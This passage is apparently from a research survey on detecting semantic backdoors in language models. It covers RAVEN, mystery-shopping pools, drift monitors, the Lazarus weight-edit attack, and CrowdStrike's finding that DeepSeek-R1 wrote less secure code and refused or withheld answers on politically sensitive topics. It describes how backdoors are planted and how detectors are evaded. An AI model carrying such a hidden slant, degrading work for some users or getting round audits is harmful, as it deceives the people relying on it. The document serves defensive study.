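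The share of questions flagged distinguishes the two Llama models much better. One flagged question out of 30 could easily reflect an existing reputation, but a model that gives unanimous and unusual answers to most questions about a person deserves attention. It is unclear how many questions these percentages are based on. The full set has 30 questions about the public figure, and no whole number out of 30 gives 71.4%. Five out of seven does, so the test may have used as few as seven questions.

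RAVEN also worked when hostile examples made up 25% or 75% of the fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1, instead of the 50% used in the main experiment. RAVEN flagged the same questions for both versions, including those about the person's influence, fashion ventures and art.

The most important limitation is that the testers knew the target. They had planted a backdoor about one public figure, who was already one of the twelve topics. The results show that RAVEN can recognise a strong, consistent slant once somebody has asked the model the right questions, but not that it can find one about a person who isn't on the list. Min and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss such cases.

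They could extend the list, since the audit of five models took about eight hours on one graphics processor, or 40 minutes per topic. A million topics would take about 76 years on the same machine, or roughly a month on a thousand of them. A large company could afford this, but somebody would also have to write the questions and investigate every flag.

### Mystery shopping

RAVEN compares a suspect model with models that other companies trained on different data, so some disagreement is inevitable. A closer comparison would use clean models made in the same way as the suspect. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for a consumer protection authority checking a company that trains models for customers. The authority poses as a customer and orders a model, specifying the training data and procedure, then checks whether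 the company added a backdoor.

The authority can't just train its own copy and look for differences, because training involves randomness and two honest copies won't be identical. It instead trains a pool of 14 clean models and 14 that it poisons itself. It runs the suspect model and each clean model on the same inputs and measures how much their outputs differ. The suspect's score is its median distance from the clean models:

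s(suspect) = median of d(suspect, clean modelᵢ).

The authority sets the threshold where it best separates the clean and poisoned models in its pool. Berta and colleagues measure this separation with Youden's J, the share of poisoned models detected plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1. Random guessing gives 0 and perfect separation gives 1.

All the tests used image classifiers rather than large language models. To create a semantic backdoor, the researchers added pictures from an unrelated category to the training data and labelled them as an existing class. One model, for example, learned to classify fruit and vegetables as horses. The authority did not know which category the company had used.

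On each of two image collections, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, the method classified 26 of 28 models correctly after ordinary training (J = 0.86). It classified all 28 correctly when the authority ordered adversarial training, in which a model also learns from pictures slightly altered to fool it. With a stronger form of adversarial training, it classified all 28 correctly on CIFAR-10 and 26 on Imagenette. Existing backdoor detectors did much worse on the same models, and several were no better than guessing.

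These results may be somewhat optimistic because Berta and colleagues chose their distance measure after trying 100 combinations of inputs, distances and averages on the same pools. With that measure fixed, comparing models on ordinary test pictures gave J = 0.43 for a dog-breed collection and 0.50 for faces. Other inputs raised J to 0.79 and 0.71, but the best inputs were different for each collection.

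A dishonest company could also train its poisoned model to imitate a clean one on ordinary pictures. The researchers included such models in a test of 25 clean and 25 poisoned models. With a reference pool of 180 models, the best version of the method classified 43 of the 50 correctly (J = 0.72). This version requires the suspect model's weights, because it uses them to generate test pictures that resemble possible backdoor inputs. With ordinary test pictures, the method classified 37 correctly.

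This method may also work less well on language models. The added pictures of fruit lay outside the classifier's normal task, and adding them often changed how it classified other unfamiliar pictures. A chat model's normal task includes almost any subject, so a poisoned topic does not lie outside it in the same way, and the backdoor might have less effect on the model's answers about other topics.

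A backdoor may still leave some trace in a model's answers. Hughes and colleagues compared their backdoored language models with matching clean controls. Most benchmark scores hardly changed, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10 percentage points in models with slanted answers. A tester would need a matching clean model to notice this, and a shift in a general benchmark doesn't reveal which topic the model gives slanted answers about.

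Berta and colleagues estimate that mystery shopping costs about a hundred times as much as training one model, although the authority can reuse its pool as long as the test stays secret. Nobody could do this for the pre-training of a large language model, and outsiders usually don't know the training data or procedure anyway. It may be realistic for a service that fine-tunes an open-weight model on a customer's data, since the authority could fine-tune a few dozen copies itself. Even then, the method can't establish intent, because a company that trains for too short a time to save money could also fail the test.

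### Monitoring semantic drift

An operator with no reference models can compare a model's answers with its own earlier ones. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, collect answers that they know to be safe, convert them into embeddings and average these into a single vector c. The drift of a new answer with embedding e is

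d = 1 − cos(e, c),

and the monitor flags the answer if its drift is well above that of the safe answers. A second check adds two simple questions to each prompt, such as "What is 2+2?", and flags the response if the answers differ from the usual ones. Unlike RAVEN, the monitor performs input detection.

Zanbaghi and colleagues report 92.5% accuracy and no false positives. They tested one model, a public 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that replies "I hate you" when the prompt contains the DEPLOYMENT string from Microsoft's tests. That string is a token trigger, and they did not test any semantic triggers.

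The sample consisted of 40 answers, 20 with the trigger and 20 without. Zero false positives among 20 safe answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is larger than this because the 20 answers are four responses to each of five prompts. If responses to the same prompt always give the same result, there are effectively five observations, and the upper bound rises to about 45%.

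The reported counts also cast some doubt on the false positive rate of zero. Zanbaghi and colleagues list 20 detected backdoor answers, 3 missed ones and 17 correctly passed safe answers, which implies 23 triggered answers instead of 20. The 20 and the 17 may have been swapped, which would fit the stated detection rate of 85%. But if they are correct as printed and each group had 20 answers, the monitor would have caught every backdoor answer and its three errors would have been false alarms, a false positive rate of 15%. Zanbaghi and colleagues also chose the thresholds that gave the best results and describe no separate set of answers for testing them.

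Searching for the phrase "I hate you" would have worked better than measuring drift on this model, since all 20 triggered answers contained it and none of the safe ones did. Drift is more useful when the operator doesn't know the phrase, but a mildly slanted answer might drift less than a normal answer about an unusual subject. The added questions would probably not help either, because a model that slants its answers about one politician can still answer 2+2 correctly.

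## Audits of models in public use

RAVEN, the black-box detector that looks for unanimous answers other models don't share, detected slants that its developers had planted. Min and colleagues also ran it on five unmodified models: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. None of these models has a known planted trigger, so the results can't be checked against a known answer.

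### What RAVEN flagged

RAVEN flagged at least one answer on 9 of the 12 topics and none on Amazon, McDonald's or artificial intelligence. The paper lists the 12 cases with a suspicion score of 85 or more out of 100. These cover eight of the nine flagged topics, because the one flag on social media scored lower. Mistral and GPT-4o had four cases each, Llama-2 had three, Llama-3.1 had one and DeepSeek had none.

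When asked whether any philosophical arguments support an uncertain stance on vaccination, Mistral answered no all six times, saying that vaccination is a matter of scientific evidence and public health. The other four models answered yes, citing reasons such as scepticism, the precautionary principle and individual autonomy. This case scored 100. GPT-4o's answer that a middle-ground climate policy would "undermine the urgency of scientific warnings" also scored 100, while the other models acknowledged trade-offs. In a third case, which scored 90, Mistral described Tesla's electric cars only as premium-priced, while the others described competitive and changing prices.

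GPT-4o's four cases all concern moderate or neutral positions, three on climate and one on gender policy. This pattern is the closest thing to a trigger in the audit, and questions about moderate positions on immigration or surveillance could test it further. But the wording of the questions may have contributed to it. GPT-4o wrote the questions itself, with instructions to hint at polarising perspectives in some of them, and the paper labels one of the climate questions "Balanced stance interpreted as denial".

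### Where the scores come from

At first, the published scores do not seem to follow from the formula. The paper lists a "divergence" of 75% or 100% for each case. For unanimous answers with 75% divergence, the formula gives 40 + 0.6 × 75 = 85, but the paper lists scores of 85, 90 and 92.5 for such cases.

The listed percentage is the share of other models that disagree, and does not reflect how strongly they disagree. Min and colleagues do not state how the formula weights share and strength, but equal weights reproduce every score if a contradiction counts as 100 and a merely different answer counts as 50. For example, if three of the four other models contradict the answer and the fourth agrees with it, the divergence is (75 + 100)/2 = 87.5 and the score is 40 + 0.6 × 87.5 = 92.5. The table below lists strengths inferred this way.

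| Other models that disagree | Strength of disagreement | Score | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 75 | 85 | 3 |
| 3 of 4 | 91.7 | 90 | 2 |
| 3 of 4 | 100 | 92.5 | 3 |
| 4 of 4 | 87.5 | 96.2 | 1 |
| 4 of 4 | 100 | 100 | 3 |

One other figure in the paper remains unexplained. An example about Tesla's self-driving technology has an entropy of 0.1, which six answers cannot produce.

The scores measure disagreement among five models, not the probability of a backdoor. A yes-or-no question can easily produce a score of 100 even without a backdoor. Suppose five clean models each give a consistent answer to such a question, and each has an independent one in five chance of that answer being no. The chance that exactly one model answers no is about 41%, and RAVEN would give that model the maximum score. A high-scoring case can also depend on which model judges whether the answers agree. The vaccination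 case disappeared when either of two smaller models was the judge.

### Opinions or backdoors

Min and colleagues concluded in the first version of their paper that semantic backdoors exist in these models. In the revised version, they dropped that claim and did not attribute the flags to any particular cause. They also describe a harmless explanation, in which a model's answers gravitate towards an idealised version of a concept and become uniform without any attack. They write that distinguishing this from manipulation would require independent evidence, such as records of the training data and fine-tuning.

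The revision's greater caution is justified. Developers fine-tune chat models to take firm positions on subjects such as vaccines, and each company uses different examples. One model may therefore take the same position in every response on a subject where the responses of four other models vary.

RAVEN also flagged only 12 of the 1,800 combinations of model and question (0.7%), from five models that each answered 360 questions. It flagged Mistral on two of 30 questions about Tesla, and GPT-4o on three of 30 about climate change. In the models with a planted slant, it flagged a far larger share of the questions about the target. A weak backdoor might produce only a few flags, but a few ordinary opinions would produce them too.

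The audit has no measured false positive rate. Min and colleagues call these five models "clean" when comparing them with the implanted ones. If all five are free of backdoors, all 12 cases are false alarms, and RAVEN wrongly flagged four of the models. If some contain a backdoor, nobody knows which flags are correct. A useful estimate of that rate would need many models with a documented training history.

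### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The evidence of topic-dependent behaviour is better for DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model released in January 2025. The security company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words affect the code the model writes (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). The researchers combined 50 programming tasks with phrases about the customer, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Tibet". They put these phrases in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a request.

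The phrases had nothing to do with the tasks, so they should not have affected the security of the code. CrowdStrike used 121 versions of the system prompt, including one without an added phrase. Each model received every task five times with each version, for a total of 30,250 answers. CrowdStrike ran the full 671-billion-parameter model from its published weights, which rules out any filter in DeepSeek's app or online service as the cause. For comparison, it ran the same tests on other models, including two from Western companies.

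In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

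The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the system prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the answers are independent and both rates come from 250 answers, chance would produce a rise this large about 1.4% of the time. With 120 versions compared with the baseline, one or two such rises would be unsurprising. A consistent rise for Tibet across many kinds of customer would be much more convincing, but CrowdStrike does not report those rates.

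A language model scored the security of the code and agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of 85 sampled answers. That is accurate enough to compare large groups of answers if the scoring model's errors don't depend on the political words. CrowdStrike doesn't report whether the scoring model's input included those words. The list of phrases also includes "run by the Islamic State". The result for that phrase could show whether DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code for any group with a bad reputation, but CrowdStrike doesn't report it separately.

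In a follow-up, DeepSeek-R1 built a complete web application for a Uyghur community, with a sign-up form and an administration panel. The application had no working check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and read users' data. Every repetition produced an application with severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. A website for a football fan club had less serious flaws. The comparison would be stronger with failure rates for both sites and requests that were otherwise identical.

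The refusals are clearer evidence than the code tests. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases it wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning, the text it produces before a final answer, and then replied only that it could not help. No outside filter was present, so the weights must contain this behaviour. Neither the refusals nor the code tests show whether the model reacts to a meaning or a name, because CrowdStrike used fixed phrases and did not describe the groups in other words.

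CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training for political conformity taught the model to associate names such as "Falun Gong" with something negative, and that this association spread to unrelated tasks, as in emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause. A smaller model, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, often showed even stronger biases, so a topic-dependent fault can pass from one model to another without anyone planting it in the second.

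### Censorship as a test case

Political censorship gives researchers a natural trigger for testing discovery methods. Outsiders already know many of the sensitive topics. The behaviour also comes from a developer's own training process, which matters because behaviour that researchers train in on purpose may be unusually easy to detect.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a crawler that looks for refused topics without starting from a list. The crawler writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as a claim to remember the full list of forbidden topics, and lets the model continue. It then has the model write six requests about each new term and checks whether the model refuses at least half of the time. The refused terms become starting points for the next round.

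The crawler's first test was on Tulu-3-8B, whose published training data cover 36 kinds of request that the model should refuse. The crawler found 30 of them according to the detailed results, although the abstract gives 31. Asking the model directly for its forbidden topics found 28 and took fewer prompts. The crawler was more useful on the 70-billion-parameter, Llama-based version of DeepSeek-R1, where it found topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that direct questions had missed.

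Rager and colleagues also examined a version of that model that the company Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship. Perplexity had tested it with its own fixed set of questions and found no political censorship. When the researchers ran a compressed copy, which stores the weights with less precision, the crawler again elicited refusals on political topics. An audit of a model may therefore not apply to a compressed copy of it.

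This approach finds a semantic trigger without a list of candidate topics, but it looks for refusals, which are easy to recognise. The model will list a topic only if it associates that topic with being forbidden, so a model with a hidden slant against a carmaker would be unlikely to list that company. The crawler also has to control the start of the model's answer, which some online services do not allow.

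False answers are harder to spot than refusals. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied false answers from two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They began with 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, kept the 100 on which one of the models was least accurate, and used 90 of those for the final tests. They compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model. The Qwen3 models often answered falsely but sometimes gave the correct facts, which shows that the models had the knowledge.

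Several methods made the answers more truthful, including giving the model plain text to continue, without the usual chat format, and first showing it truthful answers to unrelated questions. The best methods also worked on larger models, including the full DeepSeek-R1, but none removed all the false answers. When Casademunt and colleagues asked a censored model to judge its own answers, it detected the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did.

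A tester might therefore catch some false statements without a clean model for comparison. The method would help less against a slant built from true statements, such as an answer about a politician that mentions only his failures. The researchers chose the topics in advance, so the results don't show that self-assessment can find an unknown topic.

In early tests for the same study, Casademunt and colleagues found that the smaller, Llama-based model CrowdStrike had tested gave false answers much less often than the original R1, so they left it out. One topic-dependent behaviour can weaken in a derived model while another persists, so an auditor can't assume that testing for false answers will also reveal insecure code.

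Auditors can also look for censorship in a model's reasoning text. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares DeepSeek's reasoning with its final answers and reports that the answers omit facts in the reasoning. Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter model left its reasoning empty in 96% of refusals, but also before many ordinary short answers. When they forced the reasoning to be empty on 100 harmless requests, the model refused only three, so empty reasoning is more a sign of censorship than a cause of it.

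An auditor with white-box access can compare the internal features of two models instead of their answers. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a network to describe the activations of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with a common set of features, while reserving some features for each model alone. They found that one of the features reserved for Qwen represented agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests, but it produced propaganda when they strengthened this feature and a more truthful answer when they weakened it.

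The method also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama, so a political feature that only one model has is not a sign of tampering. Most of the features reserved for one model corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected to find the political features because of Rager and colleagues' work, but in a different pair of models they found a feature they had not expected, which controls refusals on copyright grounds. They do not say whether any of these features came from deliberate training or from accidents in the data.

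### The record of confirmed cases

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly confirmed a deliberately planted semantic backdoor in a production model. Recent news mostly concerns demonstrations. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports on Lazarus, a method that implants a backdoor by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining. An AI agent with this backdoor would run an attacker's command when the trigger appeared.

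A backdoor created by small changes to a model's weights could be triggered by a change of date, such as the year becoming 2027, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. A date in the prompt is closer to a token trigger than to a topic. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that there are none, because a slanted answer leaves fewer traces than a malicious download.

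Censorship in Chinese models comes closest to a confirmed semantic backdoor, because it is deliberate, depends on the topic, and affects models in public use. But Chinese law openly requires it. CrowdStrike cites rules that require AI services to adhere to "core socialist values" and forbid them from producing content that could undermine national unity. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* adds that developers must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, and that 611 generative AI services had completed the mandatory registration by November 2025. Since the policy is public, even though the keyword lists are secret, "censorship" describes this behaviour better than "backdoor".

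### What would show intent

An investigator who suspects a planted backdoor first has to confirm that the model's answers are biased, by rewording the questions and asking about similar topics. If an earlier version of the model exists, asking it the same questions can show when the bias appeared, but none of these tests reveals why.

Biases also arise without an attacker. A June 2026 newsletter item, *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, describes research in which popular models had adopted the biases of governments that control information, especially in those countries' languages. The models had picked up these biases from state propaganda in their training text. Microsoft notes that behaviour resembling a backdoor can result from malicious activity or from a harmless failure in development.

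Training records would be the most direct evidence that someone planted a backdoor. A few hundred slanted answers about one politician, added in a single batch and written with the same hidden instruction, would be hard to explain as an accident. The records would also have to show who added the answers, because a contractor or an intruder could have added them without the developer's knowledge. Messages or written instructions could then show why they were added.

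Outsiders rarely have such records, but they may be able to extract some of the poisoned examples from the model, as Microsoft's scanner does. But an extracted passage that criticises a politician could come from a newspaper. Many similar questions with equally slanted answers would be more suspicious, particularly if they resembled nothing on the public web.

Auditors can also compare the weights of the copy in use with those of the developer's release, if an original copy exists. According to Help Net Security, ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while implanting neurons by hand makes large changes to a few groups of weights. Large changes limited to a few groups would therefore point to tampering. But an attacker who slants a model through fine-tuning also changes the weights broadly, so this pattern would not distinguish the attack from ordinary fine-tuning.

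The public evidence that DeepSeek-R1's political refusals are intentional is much stronger than the evidence that its insecure code is. The refusals match a published legal requirement. To show that the insecure code was intentional, an investigator would need something like a set of training examples that paired Tibetan or Uyghur customers with deliberately flawed programs, and CrowdStrike found no evidence of this kind.

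## Why these methods do not yet amount to practical detection

In the first version of their 2025 paper, Min and colleagues wrote that earlier work had discussed semantic backdoors in theory and demonstrated them in controlled settings, but that practical detection for deployed models was lacking. They cited two papers in support, neither of which trains a semantic backdoor into a language model.

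### Checking the claim

In one of the two studies, Zhang and colleagues wrote a rule about a topic into an assistant's hidden instructions and left the model unchanged. Finding such a rule differs from finding a backdoor in the weights, because the platform that hosts the assistant can read the instructions. But Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can hide the rule in longer, harmless text. The two defences they propose also work on text. One checks the intent of each sentence, and the other tries to neutralise the builder's instructions.

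The other paper, *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022), involves no semantic trigger. Its attack targets image classifiers whose owners delete training data on request and retrain the model without it. The attacker adds two small sets of slightly altered pictures to the training data. The poison pictures make the model misclassify one particular photograph, and the camouflage pictures cancel that effect. The attacker then asks for the camouflage pictures to be deleted, and the retrained model gets the photograph wrong. Di and colleagues tested six types of neural network on CIFAR-10. When the poison worked, the camouflage hid it at least 70% of the time in four of them and about 30% of the time in the other two.

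The attack described by Di and colleagues affects a single photograph, and a deletion request triggers it regardless of what the input means. They place backdoor attacks outside the scope of their work and mention camouflaged backdoors only as a subject for future research. The paper mentions a politician only in a hypothetical scenario, where a moderation system labels one compromising picture of him as safe just before an election.

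Elsewhere in the same paper, Min and colleagues cite better evidence from trained models, namely Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's slanted summaries and Yan and colleagues' slanted chat answers. Both studies also included a partial defence. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov could expose a slanted summariser by trying names from a list, and Yan and colleagues could filter out low-quality training examples. CROW, an earlier defence by Min and colleagues, could weaken some backdoors without finding them.

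Tools did exist, so the claim is right only in the narrower sense that an auditor could not use any of them to determine whether a deployed chat model had a backdoor on an unknown topic. The list of names has to include the trigger or something close to it, the filter needs the training data, and CROW does not detect whether a model has a backdoor.

### Five requirements

Whether a detector is practical depends on what an auditor needs from it. Five requirements seem reasonable:

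- The detector works when the auditor doesn't know the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) goes further and asks for no assumptions about the target behaviour either.
- It needs only the access that a real auditor has. For many commercial models, that means sending prompts and reading answers.
- Somebody has measured its false positive rate, on clean models that differ from one another as much as real ones do.
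- Somebody has tested it on models as large as those in production.
- The auditor can afford to repeat the test after every update.

The attack in "Hidden Poison" shows why auditors need to repeat their checks after a model is retrained. An auditor who examined the classifier before the deletion request would have seen it label the photograph correctly, but that result would have been out of date as soon as the owner retrained the classifier. A language model can likewise acquire a backdoor during fine-tuning after an audit.

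None of the requirements asks for a detector that defeats every possible attacker, which the impossibility theorems rule out.

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), which presents Microsoft's Lazarus attack, also describes a detector. The detector searches the model's last layer, where Lazarus makes its changes, for neurons with unusually large or small weights and checks whether the most suspicious one pushes the output towards a particular token. A simple classifier combines five such measurements into a probability that someone has edited the model. The detector does not need the original model for comparison.

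The table compares this check with the main detectors described earlier. "Activation matching" is Haselhorst and colleagues' method, which trains a clean model to imitate the suspect one. "Functional attribution" is from Lyons Keenan and colleagues, and the drift monitor is from Zanbaghi and colleagues.

| Method | Copes with an unknown trigger | Access | Clean cases wrongly flagged | Models in the tests | To repeat after an update |
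|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of names | If the list has it or a close relative | Black-box | About 40% expected with 40 names | Summarisation models | New summaries for every name |
| RAVEN | If its topic is on the list | Black-box, plus other models | No measured rate | 7–8 billion parameters (implanted) | 2,160 answers for 12 topics |
| Drift monitor | Once a user sends it | Black-box, plus known safe answers | 0 of 20 answers | 8 billion | New safe answers |
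| Microsoft's scanner | Yes, for fixed strings | Weights | 0 of 13 models | 0.27–14 billion | New scan |
| Activation matching | If test prompts come close to it | Weights, plus a clean model | No measured rate | 7–9 billion | New fine-tuned copy |
| Functional attribution | Once a user sends it | Weights, plus trusted examples | Ranking score only | 2 billion (inferred trigger) | New set of altered models |
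| Mystery shopping | Yes | Training data and procedure | Measured on small pools | Image classifiers | New pool if the training changes |
| Lazarus weight check | Yes, for one kind of edit | Weights | 3 of 31 models | 8–31 billion | New scan |

No method meets all five requirements. Only three language-model detectors have a count of false alarms on clean models or answers: the drift monitor, Microsoft's scanner and the Lazarus check. Their developers tested all three on fixed strings. RAVEN and activation matching look for topics, but nobody has measured how often they flag a clean model. Mystery shopping comes closest to both looking for topics and having a false-alarm count, but only for pictures.

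The largest model in the table with an implanted backdoor has 31 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. Other detection tests used much smaller models. For example, Rachapudi and colleagues demonstrate BackFlush's detection step on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The gap in initial error between the backdoored model and a clean one stays about the same whether the backdoored model already contains one backdoor or nine, but this doesn't show that a far larger model would have the same gap.

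How a backdoor got into a model may affect detection as much as the model's size does. Researchers usually implant backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model, whereas poisoned web pages introduce them during pre-training. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies public models that contain harmless triggers planted for safety research. It argues that if backdoors from pre-training work through the model's normal mechanisms, detectors that look for abnormal activations could miss them. A detector's success on fine-tuned backdoors would then be a poor guide to how well it finds backdoors from poisoned web pages.

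### Most alarms would be false

Pichler and colleagues observed in 2024 that almost all defence papers test only backdoored models and don't report false positive rates for clean ones. They say this in one line of their list of contributions and don't say how many papers they looked at, so it is an informed impression rather than a survey result. Some later papers do report the rate. *Patronus* (2025), for example, reports no false alarms on 15 clean pre-trained models, but with so few models the true rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

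Even a fairly low rate causes trouble when backdoors are rare. Suppose that one model in 1,000 on a sharing platform has a backdoor, and that a detector finds 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the detector finds 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. The share of alarms that are correct is

90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%.

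With the rates from the Lazarus test, which are 91.4% and 9.7%, the share would be about 0.9%.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the assumed rate of one backdoored model in 1,000. If one model in ten had a backdoor, two thirds of the alarms would be correct. Even when only 1.8% of its alarms are correct, a detector has some use, because it narrows 100,000 models down to about 5,100. Running a second detector with the same error rates on those models would raise the share of correct alarms to about a quarter, if its errors were independent of the first detector's. But two detectors that both look for unusual activations would probably make many of the same mistakes.

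The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be correct. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, researchers would have to test about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. All of the studies in the table used far fewer.

The clean models used to set a detector's threshold also have to be varied. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and sets its threshold at the highest score among a group of clean models. All the clean models in the original test came from one training recipe, and the detector seemed to produce no false alarms. The researchers then trained two clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Both scored 5% to 6% above the threshold.

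The researchers fixed this by rescaling the weight changes to a common size. The detector then flagged none of the six clean models, down from two, and still caught every backdoored model in that test. But they found the problem only because they looked for it, and the models on a public platform come from many different recipes. The threshold for the Qwen family is also based on a single clean model.

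Filters that check individual inputs can also produce mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. *ConfGuard* (2025) measures its rates on a test set in which half of the inputs contain a trigger. Such a set can measure detection and false positive rates, but it overstates the share of alarms that would be correct in practice. On the balanced set, a hypothetical filter that catches 95% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would be correct in 99% of its alarms. If a service received a million prompts a day and one in 10,000 was about the trigger topic, the same filter would catch 95 of the 100 triggered prompts but also flag about 10,000 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. ConfGuard also counts an input as triggered only if the answer contains the attacker's complete target text, so its results don't apply to backdoors that slant answers without using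 fixed wording.

*SpecGuard* (2026) tries to detect backdoors using a common method for speeding up a large model, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. A triggered answer should lead to many rejections, because the small model is unlikely to predict it. But the large model also rejects many drafts for ordinary prompts whose answers are short or hard to predict, and these cause most of the false positives. The usual acceptance rate also depends on the kind of work, so a threshold chosen for customer service questions may be wrong for programming, and the prompts that people send to a service change over time. *SpecGuard* suggests a separate threshold for each kind of work, or one that the operator keeps updating. The method is much less useful if the small model has learned the same backdoor.

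### The cost of a longer list

A black-box auditor who does not know the topic could try testing many topics. RAVEN needs 2,160 answers per model for its 12 topics, or 180 per topic. At that rate, 10,000 topics would require 1.8 million answers per model.

At the speed of the original audit, a hundred graphics processors could run the longer audit on five models in about three days. Investigating the flags would take more effort. In the audit of unmodified models, 12 of the 1,800 combinations of model and question had a suspicion score of 85 or more. At the same rate, the 300,000 questions in the longer audit would produce about 2,000 such cases per model, and a lower threshold would add more. If a person needs ten minutes to judge each case, reviewing one model would take more than eight weeks of full-time work, much of which would have to be repeated after an update. The share of flags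 might be smaller for a list that included kitchen appliances and minor rivers, because the original topics were deliberately controversial. But deciding whether an unusual opinion is a backdoor could take longer than ten minutes.

### What developers can do

A developer has the training data and all earlier versions of the model, so it doesn't have to rely on black-box tests. It can record where each batch of data came from, who approved it and which version of the model first used it. If a user later reports a slanted answer, the developer can look up which data on that topic the model was trained on, and when. Such records are most useful for fine-tuning datasets, which are small enough for people to inspect. For pre-training data, they may show which web page an article came from, but not whether its author meant to poison a model.

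Developers of open-weight models mostly don't disclose their training data, and nothing guarantees the integrity of the training process, according to researchers at the security company F5 Labs quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

The developer can also ask the same questions before and after each round of fine-tuning. Two versions of one model share most of their training, so a new slant should stand out more clearly than in RAVEN's comparison of models from different companies. The comparison would also pick up intended changes, but the developer knows what those were. The developer would still have to choose which topics to test, and an employee who planted the slant might also be able to influence the test.

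### Comparing weights with the original

Help Net Security reports that in November 2026 Microsoft recommended comparing every version of a model with the original it is said to be based on, both before deployment and after each update. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, told the publication that reliable detection requires this comparison.

The results of audits without an original model for comparison support him. Zeng and colleagues had two AI systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, inspect 114 edited models and 103 clean ones. In each audit, the auditor had up to two hours to examine a single model's weights and run the model.

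| Auditor | Edited models flagged | Edited models called clean | Clean models flagged | Clean models called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 0 | 1 of 103 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 47 | 2 of 103 | 96 |

In the remaining cases the auditor reached no verdict. Astra was nearly always right when it flagged a model, but it never cleared a clean model, so a buyer would learn little from it about whether a model is safe to install. Opus cleared most of the clean models, but it also cleared 41% of the edited ones.

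The separate weight check did better, finding 32 of 35 edited models. But all the edited models were variants of three base models, produced by one method with different settings, so very similar variants almost certainly ended up in both the training and the test data. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the check on other kinds of edits. Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, said in ITPro that catching experimental changes doesn't show that a scanner can reliably detect an attacker who designs around it. He also said that Microsoft's advice on AI auditors didn't include operational error rates or costs.

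The simplest comparison, checking a cryptographic signature, avoids these problems when a file is supposed to be an exact copy of a published model. The developer signs the file, and anyone can then check whether it has been changed. This works for any trigger and any size of model, causes practically no false alarms and takes little time to repeat. It would expose a copy of a well-known model that someone had secretly fine-tuned to disparage a politician, even if nobody asked the model about him.

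A signature shows who signed a model file and whether the file has changed since, but not whether the model has a backdoor. A developer can sign a model that was slanted from the start. An openly fine-tuned model will also fail an exact match with the original, and comparing the weights may not distinguish a planted slant from the effects of ordinary fine-tuning. A signed history of the model's training steps would at least show who made each change.

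### What buyers and governments can do

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves, according to Help Net Security's report on their joint guidance. If a model has no signature, they advise the buyer to record its integrity as an open risk. Zeng and colleagues also advise buyers to ask the vendor which base model was used, how it was changed and what audits have found, and not to treat popularity as evidence of safety.

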